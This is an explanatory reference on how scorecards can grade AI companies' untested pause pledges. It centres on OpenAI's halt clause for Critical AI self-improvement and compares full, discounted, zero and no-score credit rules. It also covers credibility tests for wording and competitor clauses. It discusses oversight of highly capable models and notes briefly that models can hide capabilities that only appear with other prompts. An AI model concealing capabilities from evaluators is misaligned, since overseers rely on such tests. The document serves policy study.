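# Scoring AI Developers' If-Then Safety Commitments Before They Are Tested

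## What an if-then safety commitment is and when it counts as untested

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have published promises about what they will do if those models become dangerous. A typical promise is to stop training a model once tests show that it could, for instance, walk a novice through making a biological weapon. Several outside bodies rate the companies' safety practice in published scorecards. When no model has reached the threshold at which a company promised to pause, raters have to grade the promise before they can see whether the company keeps it.

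An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a certain action (the response) if a certain condition is met (the trigger). Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. A pause pledge is an if-then commitment whose response is to stop training or deploying a model until the required safeguards exist. A pledge is untested until its trigger occurs, because before then nobody can see whether the developer would keep it.

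Karnofsky's worked example shows how much detail a usable trigger needs. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The trigger is a model whose advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model.

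### One clause taken apart

Real pledges are looser. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a document in which a company sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI uses it to track three areas of capability, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. One area is AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

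The trigger is a model that can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough: "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace. At that rate, three months would produce about three new generations of model before the second sign was complete. OpenAI reports that no model has met this trigger. Its September 2026 blog post, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, reads "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today".

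To test whether the trigger has been met, OpenAI first runs automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask experts for deeper study. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment", so no score decides the finding, and the self-improvement clause has no score attached.

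OpenAI sets no deadline, either as a date or as a number of days. The halt begins when the company finds that a model has reached the threshold, and it ends when the company has written a standard for safeguards at the Critical level. That standard did not exist when the framework came out in April 2025, and the safeguards illustrated there are for the High level. Writing the standard would not by itself free the company to go on, because a separate rule still requires sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical model. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and therefore before the halt clause applied. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the framework would change.

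The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether the trigger has been met. The chief executive also runs the company that a halt would harm. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the leadership can decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI also has a competitor clause, which allows it under stated conditions to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

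### Where the form came from

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept of if-then safety commitments in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind that September, committing to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures (quoted in Karnofsky). OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its own framework. Under it, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were on, and could further develop only those that scored "high" or below.

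In May 2024, sixteen companies jointly adopted this form of commitment at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what they voluntarily agreed to do. The companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

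Karnofsky favored such pledges because the parties need not agree on whether the danger is near. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon can expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while those who think it is very far off can expect to pay for little beyond running the evaluations. This is a good argument for getting signatures, but it also means a rater can learn little from a signature, since a company that believes the trigger is remote can promise a great deal at almost no expected cost. Karnofsky doubted that voluntary promises would hold companies back in the long run once a large commercial prize was in reach, and he wrote that regulation would have to follow.

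By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, which METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them, conditions for halting development in eight, and provisions for updating the policy in all twelve.

METR's comparison also includes responses with no capability trigger. Naver has conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA for halting development, but METR lists neither among the nine companies with capability thresholds. Their triggers must be something else, such as a judgement of overall risk, which an outsider will usually find harder to check than a stated capability.

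### The states a pledge can be in

A rater who wants to grade a pledge has to place it first. There are five possibilities.

1. Untriggered: OpenAI promises to halt at Critical self-improvement and says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening.
2. Triggered and kept: after finding in August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements.
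3. Triggered and broken: four developers agreed in 2023 to let a British government institute test models before release, and by April 2024 three had reportedly not given the agreed access.
4. Trigger disputed: in August 2026 OpenAI wrote only that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra.
5. Rewritten or withdrawn before the trigger: in April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion out of its framework, and with it the limits that a high persuasion score would have set off.

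Some of these examples are hard to classify. The cyber clause in OpenAI's framework has the same "halt further development" wording as the self-improvement clause, but OpenAI continued some Astra training and evaluation that met the new requirements. Whether it kept the pledge depends on whether those requirements amount to the Critical standard that the clause calls for. The evidence for the pause is also OpenAI's own statement, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

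The example of a broken pledge is even weaker. It is secondhand, since Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* relays a report by Politico, and a company that has "yet to provide" access has not refused to provide it.

The doubt about Astra's trigger lasted less than a month. OpenAI was at first unsure of its own evidence, then rated the model Critical in its system card, the safety document that accompanied the September release (OpenAI, 2026). A disagreement between a company and outside evaluators could last much longer, because the company holds the model and most of the test results.

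Only a pledge that is still in force and has not been triggered is untested in the strict sense. A pledge that a company rewrites before it is triggered, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge in 2026, is also never tested, but a rater can weigh the company's decision to rewrite it. If people dispute whether a pledge was triggered, the rater must decide whom to believe before calling it tested or untested.

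The classification applies to individual clauses, not to a company as a whole. In autumn 2026, for example, OpenAI's framework contained one Critical clause whose trigger had occurred and another whose trigger, according to the company, had not.

### Why silence is hard to read

If a company has never announced that a model crossed a given threshold, it may have no model close to that threshold. It may also never have run the test, or it may have set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. An outsider sees only that the company made no announcement and did not pause.

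Even a developer with a detailed framework may not run a test. OpenAI applies its framework mainly to deployments, including significant agents that only its own staff use. It tests a model still in development only if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. The Safety Advisory Group then decides when to order deeper study of a model that may be nearing the Critical level.

A company can also run the test and miss the capability. Karnofsky notes that a model may seem to lack an ability and then show it with different prompts, further training or more tools. To address this, companies can try hard to draw out everything the model can do, but METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to this. OpenAI's is one of the seven, and the company treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

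*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the clause discussed above for setting its threshold too high. It argues that both signs of Critical self-improvement come too late and that nobody can measure them. It proposes that OpenAI halt when a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, by the same critic, adds that outside bodies evaluate OpenAI's models for biological and cyber risk but none does so for self-improvement. The two-month line is arbitrary, as the critic concedes. The complaint about timing is harder to dismiss, at least for the sign that takes several months to appear, because the fast progress it is meant to catch would already have happened.

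A numeric trigger helps only if outsiders can check the number. OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide capability limits. Companies would show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, and third parties cannot verify them.

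Before marking a pledge as untriggered, a rater therefore needs a dated test result for that threshold, with some indication of how far below it the model fell. The Seoul signatories agreed to monitor this distance. If a company publishes no such result, the status of its pledge is unknown, even if the company has not announced that the threshold was reached.

Waiting for models to reach every threshold will not eliminate untested commitments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, has signatories define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. There is therefore always a further tier, and any promise attached to it is untested.

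### Duties that fall due at once

The same frameworks and agreements also contain unconditional duties, which a rater can check today. In Seoul, for example, companies undertook to publish a safety framework by a set date. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the signatories that had not done so, and after NVIDIA's later publication six remained at the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework concerned AI that runs on devices. A rater can grade what these companies have done without judging what they intend to do at some future threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

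Running evaluations is also a present duty. OpenAI commits to testing every covered model before deployment and, for major deployments, to publishing the scope of the testing and the reasons for its decision. A rater can look for these in the document that accompanies each release. OpenAI may summarise or redact them, so this check is better evidence that the company reported on its testing than that the testing was good.

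Some duties fall between the two kinds. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. It also says that by the time a model reaches High in self-improvement, the company will need to have made significant progress on the safety and security investments that Critical would require. These preparations are due before the halt and leave evidence, so a rater who cannot know whether OpenAI would stop at Critical self-improvement can still check whether it has written down the safeguards that would allow it to resume.

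## Full credit, discounted credit, no credit or no score

OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical self-improvement is untested. If a scorecard has a one-point row for this promise, the rater can give the point because the promise exists (full credit), give a fraction that reflects the chance that the company will act on it (discounted credit), give nothing until the company has acted on it (no credit), or leave the row out of the grade and report it separately (no score).

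Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar problem with ordinary "if" sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) considers the remark "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", made to someone who then leaves the wire alone. In textbook logic the remark was true, because an "if" sentence is false only when the condition holds and the consequence does not. The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1936 that the remark is neither true nor false. Another proposal gives it a number, the probability of a shock supposing that the person touches the wire. These three views correspond to full credit, no score and discounted credit, in that order. No credit corresponds to counting only the sentences whose two parts both came true. The dispute is still open, so a rater cannot use logic to settle which rule is right, but several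 of the philosophers' objections also apply to scorecards.

### Full credit for a written promise

A written plan is useful before anyone has to carry it out, because staff, regulators and outsiders can find faults in its thresholds while there is still time to correct them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI and gave this as a reason for scoring firm wording above wording such as "we may consider". They also point out that a specific promise from one company makes it harder for rivals to claim that such promises are impractical. Giving full credit is also practical, because the rater needs only the text and other people can check the rater's reading.

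Giving credit for an untested commitment rewards a company for what it says. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong pledges mainly for their reputation. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies. The index compares what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public with what their companies do, and concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

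*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave some companies full marks for a promise that did not apply to them. It scored sixteen companies on eight promises made from 2023 onward, including one to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people could identify them. The average score for that promise was 92.2 percent, the highest for any promise. But eight of the companies made no audio or visual models, and all eight received full marks. Among the companies that did make such models, the average was 83.9 percent. That was still the highest for any promise, so the marks given to companies without such models did not change the order. Marks of this kind would matter more for pause pledges, where they could make up most of the marks available.

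Defenders of full credit can point out that a company whose trigger has not occurred has broken nothing, but the same is true of a company that would break its promise as soon as the trigger occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the sentence "if it snows the night before, the road will be impassable". Suppose the chance of an impassable road after snow is 0.2. Textbook logic counts the sentence as true whenever it does not snow, so if the chance of snow is 50 percent, the sentence is 60 percent likely to be true. If the chance of snow falls to 25 percent, that figure rises to 80 percent, even though the chance of an impassable road after snow has not changed. Similarly, a company can make itself less likely to break a pledge just by choosing a less likely trigger.

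### No credit before conduct

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, grades presidents' promises on results, not effort. In *The Obameter*, which tracked Barack Obama's promises, a pledge that Congress blocked counted as broken. PolitiFact kept this principle for the 75 promises it listed for Donald Trump's second term. Under this rule, a company could gain nothing by drafting a better promise, and the rater would need no theory of the company's character.

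The no-credit rule suits promises that have an end date. PolitiFact could finish scoring Obama's 533 promises after eight years, because a president who has left office can no longer keep a promise made for the term. An if-then pledge has no such date, so its score may stay at zero permanently. A company that has written down its thresholds, its safeguards and a procedure for halting gets the same zero as a company that has written nothing. The rule is especially hard on a company that prepares so early that it never has to pause.

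A zero may also come from a lack of information. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence that a company had kept its word, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the promise to protect model weights. They acknowledge that some companies may protect their weights without saying how, and that the promise fits poorly with companies that largely do not develop models. But they argue that companies that pledge in public can be expected to show proof in public. This is reasonable for a commitment that already applies, but a company cannot publish proof that it kept a pause pledge whose trigger has not occurred.

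### Discounted credit and the chances behind it

A discount tries to pay for the plan without treating it as conduct. The formula here is this reference's own illustration:

credit share = s × d × k

Here s is the chance that the pledge is still in force when the trigger arrives, d is the chance that the company then acknowledges the trigger, and k is the chance that it then takes the promised action. If s is 0.7, d is 0.8 and k is 0.75, the credit share is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42. Of 100 such pledges whose triggers arrive, on average 70 are still in force, companies acknowledge the trigger for 56, and they take the promised action for 42.

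Each chance must be conditional on success at the earlier steps. If k instead measured how often companies act at all thresholds, including ones they never acknowledged, the formula would count some failures twice. When the chances are conditional in this way, their product is the chance that the company keeps the pledge, given that the trigger occurs.

The formula leaves out the chance of the trigger by design. De Finetti's conditional bet shows why. If the condition holds, the bet wins or loses depending on whether the consequence follows. If the condition never holds, the bettor gets the stake back. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half the balls in a bag are red and 80 percent of the red balls have black spots. Someone betting that a ball drawn from the bag will have a spot if it is red should pay 0.8 of the prize. Adding more white balls would not change that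 price, because it depends only on the red ones.

Under discounted credit, an untested pledge earns the estimated probability that the company would keep it. If a company would keep a pledge 42 percent of the time and the trigger has a 50 percent chance of occurring, its expected score is 0.71 points under full credit, 0.21 under no credit and 0.42 under discounted credit. If the trigger has only a 10 percent chance of occurring, the expected scores are 0.94, 0.04 and 0.42, respectively. Discounted credit therefore prevents a company from raising its expected score by moving the threshold, provided that the rater has estimated the probability correctly.

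That proviso is the main objection, because nobody has measured s, d or k for AI companies, and the values above are invented. Past rewrites of pledges are evidence about s, and conduct at earlier thresholds is evidence about d and k, but there are few cases of either. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. That makes it hard to defend setting s at 1, but it doesn't show that 0.7 is right. Readers may also mistake a figure such as 55.2 percent for a measurement, forgetting that it came from three guesses.

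The choice of record for s also raises a question of fairness. If the rater uses the whole industry's record, a company that has never rewritten a pledge loses points because its rivals have. If the rater uses only the company's own record, there may be two or three events to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about conditional promises. Someone who promises to see a doctor if the pain gets worse has not broken the promise if the pain gets better, whatever they would have done had it got worse. A discounted score is therefore a forecast rather than a record of broken promises, and the rater should publish it as one, with the three chances beside it so that readers can put in their own.

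### No score, and the case for calling the pledge unverifiable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey imagined two people arguing about what will follow if some condition holds. If the condition turns out false, he wrote, their degrees of belief "are rendered void". Similarly, a childless person writes "not applicable" on a form that asks parents how many children they have.

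An untested pledge is harder to verify than an undisclosed practice. An auditor with enough access could find out how a company guards its model weights, but not whether OpenAI will halt at Critical self-improvement, because nobody has made that decision yet. It may fall to a different chief executive, with rivals close behind. OpenAI's current leaders may sincerely intend to stop and still be wrong about what they or their successors will do. Even for present practice, the Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. On this view, an honest scorer would record only that the pledge exists and that nobody can yet verify it.

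Audit reports already contain entries of this kind. The software firm minware (2025) published a report on its security controls for the year to September 2025. In it, management stated that the controls for one criterion "did not operate" because the circumstances that called for them had not occurred, so the year provided no test of them. *AS 2601*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, distinguishes two kinds of report on a service company's controls. One covers whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a given date. The other also covers tests of whether they worked over a period. A rater could likewise give a company one mark for the design of its pledges and another for its conduct when the conditions for acting on them were met.

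A scorecard of AI companies needs separate labels for pledges that have not come due and pledges that the rater has not examined. About ten months into its Obama tracker, PolitiFact found that a news report had taken its "No Action" rating to mean that the president had not acted on more than 300 promises. The rating covered 304 promises, but PolitiFact's staff had not yet had time to research many of them. PolitiFact renamed the category "Not Yet Rated".

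A rater who leaves out untested pledges ignores the gravest risks. Models usually reach the highest thresholds last, and companies attach their most drastic promises to those thresholds. The tested pledges are therefore a poor sample. They tend to concern milder dangers and easier responses, such as extra safeguards at release, and a company that reliably adds a safeguard may still refuse to stop training its best model. If the rater grades only tested pledges, OpenAI could delete its promise to halt at Critical self-improvement without changing its score.

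An untested promise is also different from silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the example of a person who warns that pressing a switch will cause an explosion. If nobody presses it, the speaker has not asserted that an explosion will happen, but the listener has still learned something and has a reason to leave the switch alone. A pause pledge likewise gives staff and regulators something to hold the company to. Leaving a pledge unscored is defensible only if the scorecard reports the pledge and its contents prominently elsewhere.

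### Two companies and one list of pledges

Suppose a rater wants every company to make the same ten pledges. Company A has made all ten. Four of its triggers have occurred, and it kept three of those pledges. Company B has made only four. All four of its triggers have occurred, and it also kept three. The rater can divide each company's points by the ten pledges on the list or by the number of pledges that company made.

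| Rule for untested pledges | A, out of ten | B, out of ten | A, out of pledges made | B, out of pledges made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 90% | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| Discounted credit (0.42 each) | 55.2% | 30% | 55.2% | 75% |
| No credit | 30% | 30% | 30% | 75% |

Company A earns three points out of ten for the pledges it kept. Its six untested pledges add six points under full credit, 2.52 under discounted credit and zero under no credit. Company B scores 30 percent in each case because it has no untested pledges. The two companies therefore tie under no credit, although A has accepted six obligations that B has not.

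Dividing instead by the number of pledges made puts B ahead of A under both discounted credit and no credit. B scores 75 percent because the six pledges it never made no longer count against it. A could catch up by deleting its six untested pledges, which would raise its discounted score from 55.2 to 75 percent. A rater who uses this denominator therefore rewards companies for withdrawing pledges. The better denominator is the number of pledges on a fixed list that the rater draws up in advance, though the rater then has to defend what is on the list.

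If untested pledges get no score, both companies get 75 percent on the pledges that came due. That describes their conduct so far fairly, but it is very weak evidence. Even if the four cases were a random sample of a company's behavior, three successes out of four would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 percent for the true rate. The score also doesn't reflect the difference in what the two companies have promised.

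### Reporting a range

The rater does not have to choose a single number. A's score out of ten is at least 30 percent, which is what it would get if it broke all six remaining pledges. It is at most 90 percent, if it kept them all. The rater can publish the range with the counts behind it:

- Company A: 30% to 90%. Made 10 of 10 pledges; 4 of the 10 tested, 3 kept.
- Company B: 30%. Made 4 of 10 pledges; all 4 tested, 3 kept.

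The share of pledges tested, or coverage, should be reported next to the range because it explains the width. Six of the ten pledges on A's list are untested, so the range is 60 points wide. The range narrows as triggers occur. If a fifth trigger occurs and A keeps its pledge, the range becomes 40 to 90 percent; if A breaks it, 30 to 80 percent. B has a single figure because none of its pledges has an outcome that is still open, which doesn't mean B behaved better.

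Coverage needs a stated denominator. Coverage is 40 percent for A and 100 percent for B as a share of the pledges each company made, but 40 percent for both as a share of the rater's list.

A range also shows what may happen better than an average does. Under the discount, A can expect to keep 2.52 of its six remaining pledges. The six outcomes are probably correlated, since a company that abandons one pause pledge under commercial pressure is likely to abandon others. If they were independent, A would have about a 0.5 percent chance of keeping all six and a 4 percent chance of breaking all six. In the extreme case of correlation, A has a 42 percent chance of keeping all six and otherwise breaks all six. The average is still 55.2 percent, but A's final score would be either 90 or 30 percent.

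The drawback is that readers want a ranking, and a range as wide as A's is little help in making one. A rater can mark the discounted estimate inside the range, as long as they present the range first.

### How much the guesses matter

A has six untested pledges on a list of ten, so each change of 0.1 in the credit share moves A's score by six points. The effect of s, d and k follows from that.

| s | d | k | Credit share | A's score out of ten |
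|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 48.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.315 | 48.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.308 | 48.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.165 | 39.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 81.3% |

If the rater lowers any one of the three chances by 0.2, A loses six or seven points. If the rater changes all three by 0.2, A loses about 15 points when they are lowered and gains about 26 when they are raised. Nobody could rule out either set of values on present evidence, so with the discount A could be anywhere between about 40 and 81 percent, which is not much narrower than the range the rater had without any estimates.

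Whether this affects the ranking depends on which companies are being compared. When scores are out of ten, A can never fall below B, because A's untested pledges can only add points. But suppose company C made five of the ten pledges, all five triggers occurred, and C kept every pledge it made, for a score of 50 percent. A is ahead of C if the credit share is more than one third, and behind if it is less. With the original values A leads, but lowering any single chance by 0.2 puts C ahead. A rater should therefore say that the order of A and C is unknown.

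The denominator can matter more than the guesses. If the rater divides by pledges made, A overtakes B only when the credit share exceeds 0.75. To exceed that, the three chances would have to average about 0.91, which is much higher than the record of rewritten pledges supports.

### What companies would do under each rule

Some companies will adjust to how they are rated. Under full credit, the easiest way to gain points is to promise drastic action at a very remote threshold. Stelling and colleagues concede that their criteria cannot detect a threshold set too high to catch dangerous capabilities in time. Full credit also gives a company a reason to avoid finding out that a trigger has occurred. In a parallel example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a head of department agrees to have a colleague give a series of lectures if the colleague's appointment is extended, and then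 works to make sure it isn't extended. On the textbook reading of "if", she has done what she agreed to do.

Giving untested commitments no credit creates the opposite incentive. A company would do best to choose low thresholds with easy responses, so that it could earn points soon, and it would have no reason to write plans for distant dangers. Early thresholds are not bad in themselves, but a scorecard full of easily kept promises would be little evidence of whether the company would carry out a pause.

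A discount would lead companies to argue with the rater about s, d and k, and some of that could be useful. A company might hand the decision about a trigger to an outside body to earn a higher d, which would actually make the pledge more credible. It might also add solemn wording that changes nothing. A single industry-wide discount would remove the incentive to improve, because a company could not earn a better discount by behaving well.

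With no score, a company that expects to break a pledge will want it to remain untested. Suppose that a fifth trigger occurs and A does not intend to keep the pledge. If A admits that the trigger has occurred, its record falls from three out of four, or 75 percent, to three out of five, or 60 percent. If A successfully disputes the trigger, its record stays at 75 percent. A successful dispute also helps the company under full credit and discounted credit, because it keeps the point or fraction of a point for that pledge. Only no credit removes this benefit, because untested and broken pledges both score zero.

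A rater can remove much of this advantage by counting a pledge as not kept until the company publishes the dated test result showing that the pledge is untested. If A had published such results for only four of its six untested pledges, its range would be 30 to 70 percent instead of 30 to 90.

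## Reading the wording of a pledge for credibility

A rater who discounts an untested pledge must judge how likely the company is to acknowledge that the trigger has occurred and then act. For most pledges, the main evidence so far is the wording, which is a credibility signal, meaning a feature that raters can see before the trigger occurs and that helps them predict whether the company will keep the pledge.

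To catch a company breaking a pledge, outsiders must show that the trigger occurred and that the promised response did not follow. Suppose a company promises "appropriate" safeguards once a model poses "significant" risk. If a worrying model appears and the company carries on as before, it can say that the risk is not significant or that its existing safeguards are appropriate, and nobody can prove otherwise. The company may have been sincere when it wrote the pledge, but the vague wording makes it easier to back out later.

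### Four tests for a clause

A trigger is measurable if two competent outsiders with the same test results would agree on whether it has occurred. Raters have a precedent for expecting this, since the European Union's code of practice, as quoted by METR, already has signatories define measurable risk tiers. Outsiders also need some access to the results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but shared it only with selected organizations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Keeping the list secret is reasonable because it could guide someone looking for dangerous uses. A rater could still give some credit if one of those organizations publicly confirmed whether a model had reached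 a listed capability.

The company should also name its response in advance, using a verb that commits it to act. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, faults OpenAI for not specifying its responses to Critical thresholds. Other companies promise to develop safeguards when they need them. This may be sensible while the science is at an early stage, but outsiders cannot judge whether safeguards are adequate until someone describes them.

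Without a deadline, outsiders cannot tell when a delay becomes a breach. A promise about release has a natural deadline, because everyone can see when a company releases a model. Training happens out of sight, so a promise to stop training needs a date or a number of days. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the word "promptly" when discussing how it would reduce interim risk, which could mean within a day or within three months.

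Exceptions are easy to miss because companies often put them in definitions or in sections on governance. OpenAI, for instance, lets its leadership accept residual risks. An exception does little harm if outsiders can check whether its conditions hold, but if a company can grant itself the exception in private, the pledge may not constrain the company at all.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues look for numbers in both the "if" and the "then" of a commitment. A key risk indicator measures how high the risk is, usually by a model's score on a capability test. A key control indicator measures how well safeguards work, such as by how often attempts to trick a model succeed. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must meet a set level too, and if it cannot, the company should pause. They score each criterion from 0 to 100 percent.

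| What the framework should contain | Marks of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Numerical capability thresholds | Eight at 10% or below, none above 25% |
| Numerical standards for deployment safeguards | None above 10% |
| Standards for measures against loss of control | Eight at 0% |
| A clear policy to stop if safeguards fall short | Eight at 25% or below |

Security against theft scored higher than safeguards against misuse. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90 percent for describing the security it requires at each capability level, although SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Google DeepMind refers to security levels defined by the research organization RAND, so outsiders have a standard to check against. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can draw on established cybersecurity practice, while safe deployment of AI has no equivalent.

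The second row of the table needs a qualification. Stelling and colleagues write that no company specifies a measurable safeguard threshold, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. But xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, sets a similar threshold, under which xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. xAI may still have scored so low because the criterion required a numerical safeguard standard for every capability threshold. The result is better evidence that companies do not match safeguard numbers to capability thresholds than that they publish no safeguard numbers.

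Most of the frameworks use discretionary language for pauses, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so it could leave the system running without violating its policy. Meta, by contrast, wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

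Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently suit internal learning better than outside accountability. They accept that independent audits can make up for some loose wording, because an auditor can examine what a company does whether or not it made a firm public promise. A rater should therefore treat a vague clause as weak evidence about the pledge, not as proof that the company's internal practice is poor.

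### A sharper clause and a vaguer one

OpenAI's trigger for Critical self-improvement is one of the more precise ones because it specifies progress at five times the 2024 pace. Microsoft's threshold for High risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, as quoted by METR, is less precise. One way for a model to reach it is to give "a meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled actor's" ability to develop and deliver a known threat.

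Microsoft specifies the kind of threat and the kind of person, such as someone with a scientific or technical education, but not the amount of help. If a trial showed that a model raised such a person's chance of success from 2 to 3 percent, one evaluator could correctly call that a 50 percent increase and another an increase of one percentage point. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing.

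OpenAI's ratio is less precise than it seems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) describes its thresholds as ones "we can measure." *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company has not defined a generational improvement, given a way to compare progress between releases, or said how long "several months" is. The last omission alone makes a large difference, because at five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring 15 months' worth of progress and seven months would bring almost three years' worth. The critique's own estimate of about three years fits the longer period.

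Another reason to grade clauses separately is that a company can write both precise and vague ones in the same document. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which is no more exact than Microsoft's wording, although OpenAI specifies the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

Raters also need to check that they are quoting the current version of a pledge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, still applied the April 2025 framework, although the company had already announced a rewrite. The Microsoft wording is as METR recorded it in December 2025.

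### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause weakens or cancels a pledge depending on what rival companies do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such clauses, explicit or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. The rationale is based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what is already there. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on a company's own model may make the world little safer.

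The three versions that Stelling and colleagues criticize work differently. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

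Google DeepMind made its exception part of how it sets safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its framework, it may adjust the recommended security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. It also wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Stelling and colleagues add that the company can justify a deployment under this version by comparing the added risk with that of competitors.

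Meta put the comparison in the trigger itself. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two companies use this definition and release equally dangerous models. If either model were removed, the other could still cause the catastrophe, so neither reaches the threshold. A rater who looks only for exceptions would miss this, because neither company has to invoke one.

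Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to make the worker ill. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions reject that argument and hold every operator liable.

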